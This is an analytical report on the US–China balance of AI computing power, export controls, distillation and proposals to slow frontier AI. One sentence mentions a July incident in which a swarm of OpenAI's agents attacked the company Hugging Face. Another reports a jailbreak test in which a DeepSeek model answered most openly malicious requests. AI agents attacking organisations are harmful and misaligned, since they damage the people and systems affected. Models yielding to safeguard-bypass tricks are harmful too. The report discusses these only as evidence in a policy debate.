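The United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI clusters in May 2025 and China had 15 percent, by Epoch AI's count. The count comes from the research behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by researchers at Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Phillips-Robins and colleagues give the same American share for the same month, so their figure is not independent confirmation. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figure as a lower bound, because the count includes only verified systems and China discloses little about its computing.

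Other estimates are based on the chips themselves. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China made itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts by owner instead, and finds that Chinese companies held just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. That figure excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

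ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates each source separately, which shows how 5 percent becomes 14. The shares below are of the 20 million H100-equivalents that leading chip designers had sold worldwide.

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | Running total | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 0.46 million | 0.46 million | 2 percent |
| Huawei's chips | 0.70 million | 1.16 million | 6 percent |
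| Other Chinese makers' chips | 0.20 million | 1.36 million | 7 percent |
| Smuggled chips | 0.45 million | 1.82 million | 9 percent |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 2.84 million | 14 percent |

The second row roughly matches Epoch AI's share by ownership, and the fourth roughly matches its share by location. The last two rows are the least certain. ChinaTalk's range for smuggled chips is 0.19 million to 1.35 million, and Epoch AI's median is higher, at 0.66 million. ChinaTalk's range for the total is 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

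Two checks support the middle of that range. A colleague of the author worked backward from the computing that Chinese models need and also reached about 2.8 million. A reader of the article pointed to a speech in which a Chinese official put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. If the official meant 16-bit operations, that equals about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million, which excludes the rented chips.

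A reasonable starting point for comparing what each side can use is therefore 14.4 million H100-equivalents for America (72 percent of 20 million) and 2.8 million for China, a ratio of 5.1 to 1. The American figure counts chips by location, so it omits chips that American companies run abroad and includes some chips in America that foreigners rent.

These figures also include delivered chips that are not yet running. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million were running at the end of 2025, assuming chips typically start running a quarter after they are sold. If chips waited equally long in both countries, the ratio would stay roughly the same. But if an extra tenth of American chips were waiting for power, the ratio of running compute would fall from 5.1 to 4.6.

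### How fast each side can grow

At a power-bound site, usable compute is power multiplied by performance per watt. The growth factors multiply in the same way:

American growth = growth in power × growth in performance per watt

Epoch AI finds that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40 percent a year. If American AI data centers get 50 percent more power, their compute grows by a factor of:

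1.5 × 1.4 = 2.1

Even when short of power, America can therefore still double its compute every year. But doing so is not automatic, because better new chips do not improve the old ones. Suppose America starts the year with chips that use 100 units of power to do 100 units of work. If it keeps those chips and adds 50 units of power for new ones, the new chips must do 2.2 times as much work per watt as the old ones to bring the total to 210.

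That is feasible while the installed chips come from several generations. Counting overhead, a B200 at 2 kilowatts does about 1.7 times as much 8-bit work per watt as an H200 at 1.5 kilowatts, and a Rubin at 2.5 kilowatts does about 5.3 times as much as the H200. American compute could grow by more than 2.1 times in years when Rubins arrive in quantity, and by less when buyers are between generations.

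China's growth depends on different quantities, since it has power to spare:

Chinese growth = growth in the number of chips × growth in performance per chip

The ratio narrows only if China's product is larger than America's, which is 2.1. If China's chips improve by 40 percent a year, the number it adds has to grow by more than 50 percent a year. UBS forecasts that domestic shipments will grow by about 44 percent, which would give a product of 2.0. If each chip improved by only 20 percent a year, the number added would have to grow by more than 75 percent a year.

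Huawei plans to double the performance of its chips with each of the next two generations. But Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to raise transistor density by only about 20 percent, so Huawei will have to get most of the improvement by putting more silicon into each package. Doubling the silicon in a chip doubles its performance but halves the number of chips that can be made from the same wafers. Applying that improvement to a forecast for the number of chips would therefore overstate China's computing power unless its factories also make more wafers.

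Epoch AI's comparison of Huawei with Nvidia shows the two factors moving in opposite directions. It looks at what Huawei could produce with Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM) alone:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Compute produced | about 200 times | about 100 times |

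China's memory shortage eases a great deal in two years, but Nvidia's better chips cancel most of the gain. By then, weak chips would hold China back as much as the lack of memory. Nvidia's advantage in memory bandwidth, which matters most for generating answers, falls further, from 71 times to 32 times.

Huawei's total output in 2026 is higher than that comparison implies. Epoch AI estimates it at 0.88 million H100-equivalents, nearly 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. But only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips in that estimate use Chinese-made HBM. Half use a slower type of memory that Chinese factories could supply, and about a third use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. With Chinese-made HBM alone, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 1 percent of Nvidia's nearly 100 million. Its 2026 share on the same basis is about 0.5 percent, so the drop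 from 4 percent to 1 percent does not by itself mean that Huawei is falling behind.

### Four cases to 2030

The cases below are original calculations. They are meant to show how the two shortages interact, and nobody should read the figures for 2030 as forecasts. The first case assumes that power stays tight in America and that the controls hold:

- American compute grows 2.5-fold in 2026, from 14.4 million to 36 million H100-equivalents, because chips and memory were probably scarcer than power that year. Epoch AI finds that the capacity sold each quarter has grown at that rate since 2024, though it sees weak signs of a slowdown.
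- From 2027, American compute grows 2.1-fold a year. Grid additions and on-site plants could raise AI data center power from about 19 GW at the end of 2026 to 100 GW at the end of 2030, or roughly 50 percent a year.
- Chinese companies make 1.3 million H100-equivalents in 2026. This is Epoch AI's figure for Huawei plus half as much again for other makers. Output then grows 40 percent a year, with 20 percent more chips that are each 17 percent better.
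- China gains 1.4 million H100-equivalents from foreign chips in 2026, mostly by renting. After that, it adds 0.3 million smuggled H100-equivalents a year, and its rented compute stays level.
- Every chip keeps running until 2030.

Under these assumptions China has 5.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. The other three cases each change one thing.

In the second case, the American power shortage eases first. Data centers stop being short of power at the start of 2029, the early end of the likely range, and American compute then grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with the supply of chips.

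In the third case, Chinese output rises first and doubles every year, reaching 20.8 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is consistent with an optimistic scenario from Epoch AI, in which China expands its memory factories enough for Huawei alone to make 12 to 18 million.

In the fourth case, Washington and Beijing both allow sales of current Nvidia chips, and China buys a fifth of Nvidia's output from 2027. That share is close to the 20 to 25 percent of revenue that Nvidia earned in China before the controls. Nvidia's output doubles every year from 23 million, and America loses nothing because its buyers lacked the electricity to run the chips that China buys.

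| | Ratio, end of 2028 | Ratio, end of 2030 | Gap, end of 2030 (H100-equivalents) | Delay, end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power tight, controls tight | 15 | 36 | 680 million | 4.7 years |
| Power eases first | 15 | 51 | 973 million | 4.7 years |
| Chinese output rises first | 11 | 15 | 654 million | 3.7 years |
| Sales of current chips expand | 4.2 | 4.4 | 542 million | 2 years |

For comparison, the ratio at the end of 2026 is 6.5, the gap is about 30 million H100-equivalents and the delay is about two years.

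The gap between America and China grows at least 17-fold in every case, so by that measure the lead widens under every policy. The ratio of America's level to China's falls only when China buys current chips, and even then it stays above 4. China's delay is the same whether or not America's electricity shortage eases in 2029, because America passed China's 2030 level during 2026.

Doubling Chinese output every year isn't enough to narrow the ratio of American to Chinese compute, partly because a stock of chips takes time to build up. To keep the ratio at 6.5 while American compute grows 2.1-fold a year, Chinese output would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year for four years. Annual output would then reach about 64 million H100-equivalents in 2030, several times the figure in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario.

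### Which assumption matters most

Expanded sales have by far the largest effect, reducing the 2030 ratio from 36 to 4.4. The table shows how changing one other assumption instead affects the ratio of 36.

| Change to the first case | Ratio, end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| American power stops growing after 2026 | 7 |
| Performance per watt improves 20 percent a year instead of 40 | 19 |
| China also buys 3 million H200s every year from 2027 | 22 |
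| American power grows 38 percent a year | 26 |
| China started with 4.8 million H100-equivalents, the top of ChinaTalk's range | 32 |
| Chinese companies lose all their rented compute in 2027 | 40 |

In the first row, America adds no power but roughly keeps its present ratio, because performance per watt rises about as fast as China's stock of compute. Operators would have to keep replacing old chips to get that gain, and few had begun by early 2026. If Chinese output also doubled every year, the ratio would fall to 3. A severe American power shortage can therefore narrow the lead, but only if Chinese output also grows fast.

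The 38 percent row reflects uncertainty about how much power American AI uses now. The estimate of 10 GW at the start of 2026 comes from a count of large sites, but America's share of the roughly 30 GW that AI chips needed worldwide would be about 22 GW. Adding the same number of gigawatts to that larger base gives slower percentage growth.

Selling H200s has much less effect than selling current chips. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent in any year, while Nvidia's total output grows. Three million H200s would equal about 13 percent of Nvidia's 2026 output on Epoch AI's estimate and about 3 percent of its 2028 output. The ratio would still widen, but more slowly. A rule that let China buy chips one generation behind the best would allow better chips every year, so its effect would be closer to that of the fourth case.

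China would have enough electricity to run the chips in the fourth case. By 2030 the imports would total 138 million H100-equivalents, which would need about 39 GW if they were as efficient as Nvidia's Rubin. That is less than a third of the effective generating capacity China added in 2024.

Most of the change in the ratio comes from what China gains rather than from the diversion of chips away from American buyers. If American buyers had the power to run the chips, and lost chips equal to 72 percent of what China bought, the ratio in 2030 would be 3.8 instead of 4.4.

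All these ratios use peak arithmetic performance, and other measures would give different results. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents, a measure that also accounts for memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold. Most of the newest systems go to American companies, so the American lead in running agents may be growing faster than the table suggests.

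### The Institute for Progress and the B30A

The best-known scenarios concern a chip that Washington never allowed China to buy. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) examined the B30A, a Blackwell cut down to half the performance of Nvidia's B300 for about half the price. A Chinese company could have matched an American training cluster by buying twice as many, at a total cost only about 20 percent higher. IFP estimated the ratio of American to Chinese compute under nine sets of assumptions, including these:

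| Policy and outcome in 2026 | American advantage |
|---|---|
| No exports and no smuggling | 31 times |
| No exports, but China smuggles 4 percent of American chips | 11 to 12 times |
| China buys 26 percent of the chips Nvidia planned to make | 3.3 to 4 times |
| China buys 45 percent of them | 1.7 to 2.4 times |
| All American chipmakers sell to China on a large scale | from 1.6 times to a Chinese advantage of 1.1 times |

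In each range, the figure that is better for America assumes that chipmakers can expand production to serve China. The worse figure assumes that they can't, so every chip for China leaves one fewer for everyone else.

IFP's ratio of 31 compares only the compute each country would acquire in 2026. America would get three-quarters of the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s, and China would make the equivalent of 167,000. Adding these amounts to the starting stocks, 14.4 million H100-equivalents for America and 2.8 million for China, gives America a lead of about 10 to 1 in total compute. The B30A sales in the third row would cut that lead by more than half, to 4.4 to 1, if enough chips were produced for everyone.

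A ratio this high is also very sensitive to small Chinese gains. Smuggling 4 percent of American output barely reduces American supply but makes China's total 2.7 times as large. Without exports or smuggling, the ratio would fall to 15 if Chinese companies made 1.3 million H100-equivalents in 2026, about twice what IFP assumed.

### McGuire's H200 exports

McGuire's scenario included three million H200s in 2026 and another 4.5 million in 2027. Despite the increase, the 2027 chips would make up only 3 percent of Nvidia's computing power that year, down from 9 percent in 2026.

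Three million H200s would have raised China's compute at the end of 2026 from 5.5 million to 8.5 million H100-equivalents and cut the ratio of American to Chinese compute from 6.5 to 4.2. At most about 60,000 had reached the mainland by November. McGuire was right that the sales he feared would have had a large immediate effect, but it would have faded in a few years unless Washington had kept approving better chips.

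### The AI Futures Project and the leading laboratories

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected the ratio to stay about the same. Its *Why America Wins* estimated that America had 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024, China 15 percent and everyone else 10 percent, and that these shares would hold through 2027. It assumed that smuggling would continue at its present rate and Chinese production would rise. In the first of the four cases, by contrast, the ratio reaches about 10 at the end of 2027, mainly because Chinese companies can't rent more chips abroad.

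The group did not expect energy to be a big obstacle for America by 2027 or 2028, but thought the 2030s would favor China. With weak enforcement of the controls, it expected the American lead to be close to zero in 2030. A lead that small would require China to make or import far more chips than in any of the four cases. With strong enforcement, it thought the lead could last until 2035 or beyond.

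Its most useful point is that the American lead also depends on how each country divides its compute. In its scenario, the United States has five times as much compute as China. But China gathers two-thirds of its chips into one national project, which then has 10 percent of the world's compute. The leading American company has 15 to 20 percent, only 1.5 to 2 times as much.

American compute is widely spread. Five large companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, but they use it for advertising, search and cloud customers as well as for new models. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents. If China had somehow pooled all 2.8 million of its H100-equivalents in one project, that project would have had more compute than the average of those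 three laboratories.

China was far from doing that. More than a third of its compute was in other countries, and the rest belonged to many companies using incompatible chips. The data center Huawei built with its own chips in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center.

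## What the controls still do to the race

The leading American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, yet their best models are only months ahead. Export controls may therefore deny China many chips and still delay it very little.

### How far behind Chinese models are

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. Epoch AI dates each model by its public release. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese labs seem to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk adds two months to the estimated capability lag.

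Epoch AI has also found a four-month gap between open models, which anyone can download, and closed ones, which run only on computers their developers control. American companies release open models too, and Chinese companies keep some closed, so this gap does not compare the two countries. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, says that Chinese labs seem to be moving away from open releases. If so, the gap between open and closed models will become a poorer guide to China's position.

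The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. The estimate covers only that skill, but Patel and Wildeford wanted time to prepare for cyberattacks most of all.

Graylin, a critic of the controls, gives the shortest estimate of China's lag. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, a paper for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, he says it has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three. He notes that the Chinese models released around the 2026 Lunar New Year scored within a few percent of the leading American ones. But a few percent on a benchmark can represent many months of work if most models already score near the top. At the high end, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead, according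 to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, countries | Publicly released Chinese and American models | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI, open and closed | Downloadable models and closed ones | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Two Chinese models on cyber tasks | 4–7 months |
| ChinaTalk | Epoch AI's average plus time spent in-house | About 9 months |
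| Graylin | Chinese and American frontier models | 2–3 months |
| Amodei | His own judgment of the largest usual lead | 6–12 months |

All these estimates depend on models that outsiders can see. CSIS expects China to hide important advances, and thinks Washington might not discover them for one or two years.

### Why 16 times the compute buys only months

IFP estimates that a 16-fold advantage in compute should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months, based on how AI capabilities have grown with compute in the past. Sixteen is two doubled three times, so on this estimate each doubling of the advantage is worth a little over three months:

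lead from compute ≈ 3.25 months × log₂(compute ratio)

The lead is short because a follower's compute keeps growing while the compute needed for any given capability falls. McGuire put the growth in compute for leading training runs at 4.2-fold a year. For IFP's estimate of a 13-month lead to fit that rate, better methods would have to cut the compute needed for a given capability about 3.1-fold a year. For example, if an American lab uses 160 units of compute to reach a new capability when a Chinese lab has 10, then 13 months later the same capability takes only 47 units, and the Chinese lab's compute has also grown to 47.

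The cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5 also fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, according to Stanford's AI Index, which Jin and colleagues cite. Cheaper hardware and better methods both contributed. Jin and colleagues also found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers shifted toward work that saves compute, such as compressing models and running them more efficiently. But good methods spread in both directions, and ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who sees little reason to expect labs with less compute to discover them faster, since labs with more can run more experiments.

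A follower can shorten the lag further by copying. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. IFP estimates that unauthorized distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months, which leaves a lag close to Epoch AI's figure of seven months. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese labs gain somewhat more than that by following closely, because they can also read about proven techniques, get ideas by hiring rivals' staff or stealing, and buy training data for less a few months after American labs do.

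Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of distilling its models on a large scale. In September 2026 it attributed 151 million exchanges with its Claude models to an Alibaba campaign aimed at software engineering and other long tasks. Anthropic has a commercial reason to stress copying, because it loses business to cheap Chinese models. Graylin doubts that copying explains most of China's progress. He points out that labs everywhere distill models and researchers in China publish more than 40 percent of the world's AI papers.

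IFP's estimate can also be used to calculate roughly how many months the controls add to America's lead. Selling China three million H200s would have cut the ratio of American to Chinese compute at the end of 2026 from 6.5 to 4.2, shortening the lead by about two months, or one if copying recovers half. In 2030, the ratio would be 36 under tight controls and 4.4 with large sales of current chips, a difference of about ten months, or five after copying. The estimates in months are this report's own. They apply a rule about leading labs to national totals and assume that past rates of progress continue.

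By the same rule, stopping distillation would lengthen the lag as much as quadrupling the American advantage in compute would. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that new safeguards have cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. Even when a developer hides a coding model's reasoning, programmers can still see the actions it takes. Chip controls also help against distillation, because a lab needs a lot of compute to make use of what it copies.

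An American power shortage would lengthen the delay that a given ratio produces, but would not slow China itself. If leading training runs grew only 2.1-fold a year, each doubling of the ratio would add about 4.4 months of delay instead of 3.25.

### What compute buys after training

Copying can give a Chinese lab a better model, but not the chips to run it. The number of AI agents a country can run at once is:

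agents = compute set aside for running models / compute per agent

If both countries had equally good models and used the same share of their compute to run agents, America, with 6.5 times the compute, could run 6.5 times as many. Better methods reduce the compute each agent needs in both countries, so they do not change that ratio. Chip controls therefore limit how much work China can do with AI more directly than they limit the quality of its models.

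Anthropic reports that executives at leading Chinese labs call the shortage of compute a main limit on their progress and blame export controls for it. It quotes an unnamed executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge." Anthropic wants tighter controls and chose which remarks to include, but the founder of DeepSeek and the leaders of Alibaba's Qwen team have said similar things.

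Chinese labs, particularly startups, lack capital as well as compute, according to Brookings, a Washington think tank. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, an average of about $4.4 billion a quarter. Microsoft spent ten times that quarterly average in the third quarter of 2026, though not all of it on AI. Many Chinese startups could not buy the chips they need even if Washington allowed unlimited sales.

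AI research may be the most important use of a large stock of chips. Labs already use models to write code and run experiments. Anthropic argues that more compute allows more experiments, which lead to better methods, which let labs get more from the same compute. This cycle should speed up as models do more of the research. If Anthropic is right, the rule that each doubling of compute adds about three months will understate America's future lead. The effect will be weaker if the new methods quickly reach China.

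Graylin thinks the lead matters less than how widely a country uses AI. ByteDance's Doubao chatbot has more than 100 million daily users, so the chip shortage has not kept Chinese companies from serving a mass market. He adds that some small Qwen models run on an iPhone and perform about as well as the best models of a year earlier. Controls on data center chips cannot stop people from running such models on their own devices. But a phone cannot run thousands of agents that look for software vulnerabilities, so his evidence is stronger for everyday uses than for the uses that worry Patel and Wildeford.

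He makes a better case about the armed forces. The American military can take more than 12 months to certify a model for classified work, which is longer than most estimates of the capability lag. It reportedly used a 20-month-old model to plan its recent operations against Iran. Civilian defenders can move faster. Anthropic says Firefox's developers, with access to Claude Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025.

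### Bargaining with chips

The United States got little from China for allowing H200 sales. The published terms set conditions for exporters and buyers and gave the US government 25 percent of the price, but they required nothing of the Chinese government. If buyers had taken all of the roughly 880,000 approved chips at $27,000 each, the US share would have been about $5.9 billion. Nvidia's licensed sales in China were at most $3.3 billion over two quarters, so the US share was at most about $0.8 billion.

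Beijing's limits on imports explain the difference, and they also reduce what Washington can ask for. If China intends to admit only 200,000 H200s, a license for 880,000 is worth no more to it than one for 200,000, and Washington gains no leverage by threatening to withdraw the rest. Chinese companies clearly want more, since they have paid several times the licensed price on the black market, but Washington negotiates with the Chinese government, which wants those companies to buy Chinese chips.

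Beijing may have been holding out for something better when it refused, as McGuire suspected with the H20. If so, Washington still has valuable things to offer, such as Blackwells, memory, chipmaking equipment and access to rented chips abroad. Rentals may be the most useful in a negotiation because Chinese companies already depend on them and Washington could offer to relax the restriction in its November 2026 rule.

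China can bargain with materials that American industry needs. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* describes a 2025 truce in which Beijing guaranteed supplies of rare earths, used in products such as missiles and drones, in return for lower tariffs. By September 2026 the Trump administration had held back from harsher measures against smuggling in Southeast Asia and from sanctions on Chinese companies that distill American models. Kyle Chan of Brookings told NDTV that Washington "has to tread carefully" because Beijing can retaliate. He added that American data centers use many Chinese components, so retaliation could also slow the construction America needs to end its power shortage.

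This restraint ended in November, when the government blacklisted Megaspeed and restricted remote access to chips abroad. China's ability to retaliate may have delayed these measures.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, and on September 25 the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue." Beijing is unlikely to have agreed in order to get H200s, because it was turning most of them away at the time. But the dialogue gives the two governments a place to discuss limits on AI, and possibly to trade easier access to chips for those limits.

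Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will never accept an agreement to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They say the United States should therefore be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a deal under which both countries slow down. Washington would have to be willing to ease off once China complied, which is hard to combine with a policy of keeping the largest possible lead.

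### Would a longer lead let American labs slow down?

Anthropic argues that controls make it easier for American companies and governments to be careful. If Chinese labs are close behind, companies will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. Anthropic thinks that tighter chip controls and an end to distillation could give America a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It also expects Beijing to be more willing to cooperate on safety if America is well ahead.

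Amodei has held this view since at least early 2025, when he told ChinaTalk that his concern about a race and his support for export controls "aren't really opposed." Anthropic adds that Chinese labs take fewer precautions. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results. In an American government test, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models.

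ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a critical newsletter article, accuses the company of holding these beliefs more confidently than the facts justify. The figure of 12 to 24 months is certainly as much a goal as an estimate. By the rule above, adding six months to the lead through compute alone would require almost a fourfold increase in America's advantage. If copying kept recovering half the gain, it would require twice as many doublings.

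In September 2026 Amodei called for slowing down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because models were helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed by the July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once.
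2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

He thinks that even one or two extra years before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger. But he puts the American lead at no more than 6 to 12 months. If American labs lost a month of lead for every month they slowed down, they would use up the lead before they had the time he wants.

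ChinaTalk argues that slowing down would reduce America's lead by less than that. If American labs held back new models for an extra six months, Chinese labs would have to learn from models that were six months older, so the true gap might hardly change. A limit on compute would reduce the lead more, but by a smaller proportion than the cut in compute. If American labs halved the compute they used and their advantage fell from 16-fold to eightfold, the rule above implies that their lead from compute would fall from 13 months to a little under 10. If Chinese labs still made up half of that lead by copying, their lag would shrink from 6.5 months to about 5. That calculation covers a single cut, and a limit that held down the growth of American compute every year would shrink the lead further.

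The events of late 2026 support only part of Anthropic's argument. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. It also barred each new frontier model for 14 days from helping to develop later ones, except in safety work. A lead of more than six weeks over China made the training delay less risky. But Google had the same lead and released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18.

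American labs are closer to one another than China is to them. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Chip controls do nothing about that rivalry, so he wants Congress to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic itself pushes others to go faster by racing toward superintelligence while trying to set a good example.

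The government also refused to slow down, despite America's lead. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that President Trump rejected slowing down because America had to stay ahead of China, saying that "whoever wins AI wins." A president who thinks the winner takes everything has no reason to give up any of a lead for safety, however long the lead is. A secure lead may be necessary for America to slow down on its own, but it was not enough in 2026.

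### Does denial make joint restraint harder?

Graylin thinks the controls make cooperation less likely. He argues that they push China to build its own supply chain, which leaves Washington with less to bargain with later. He also says, "Every diplomatic channel closed over chips is a safety conversation not happening." He would limit the controls to genuine military uses and to threats such as biological and nuclear weapons, though he accepts that broader controls might buy time in a war.

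His argument uses the stag hunt, a problem from game theory. Two hunters can catch a stag together and eat for four weeks, or each can hunt hares alone and eat for one week. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing, so the stag is the better choice for a hunter who thinks the chance of the other joining is above one in four. Cooperation therefore depends on trust, and policies that reduce trust can make both sides worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player does better in a single round by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does.

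Graylin compares the AI race to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch the stag only by cooperating. He sees America as pursuing the stag, superintelligent AI, without China. The comparison fits superintelligence poorly, because one country might well build it alone. It fits safety better, since neither country can fully protect itself from dangerous AI that the other develops or releases. Graylin thinks a repeated prisoner's dilemma describes the military side of the competition.

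Beijing's response to Amodei's September essay suggests that an appeal for joint restraint is less convincing when it comes with a plan to keep the other side behind. Amodei asked for global coordination, but also for stricter controls on chips, smuggling and distillation, with a democratic lead "as large as possible." The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and "exclude China from the global" system of AI governance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

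The controls may also encourage the release of open models, which makes AI harder to contain. Anthropic warns that anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards. Chinese companies also had commercial reasons to publish their models. But if the controls caused part of the rise in open-model work that Jin and colleagues measured, they have helped spread the dangerous capabilities they were meant to keep from China.

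Other events weaken Graylin's argument. American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue in 2024, after the main chip controls had taken effect, and agreed on another in 2026 while those controls were still in force. The offer of H200s also won little goodwill in Beijing. This suggests that the rivalry has deeper causes than chip policy, though Beijing may also have expected Washington to reverse its policy again.

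Talks are a much weaker test than an agreement to slow down, which the two countries have never reached. The November rule on rented chips will be a better test, because it threatens a larger source of Chinese compute than the H200 was. If Beijing keeps the incident channel open while its companies lose access to those chips, Graylin's fear that denial closes off cooperation will look exaggerated. If Beijing withdraws from the channel, Washington will have delayed China by some months but lost one of the few ways to find out what China does with its most dangerous models.
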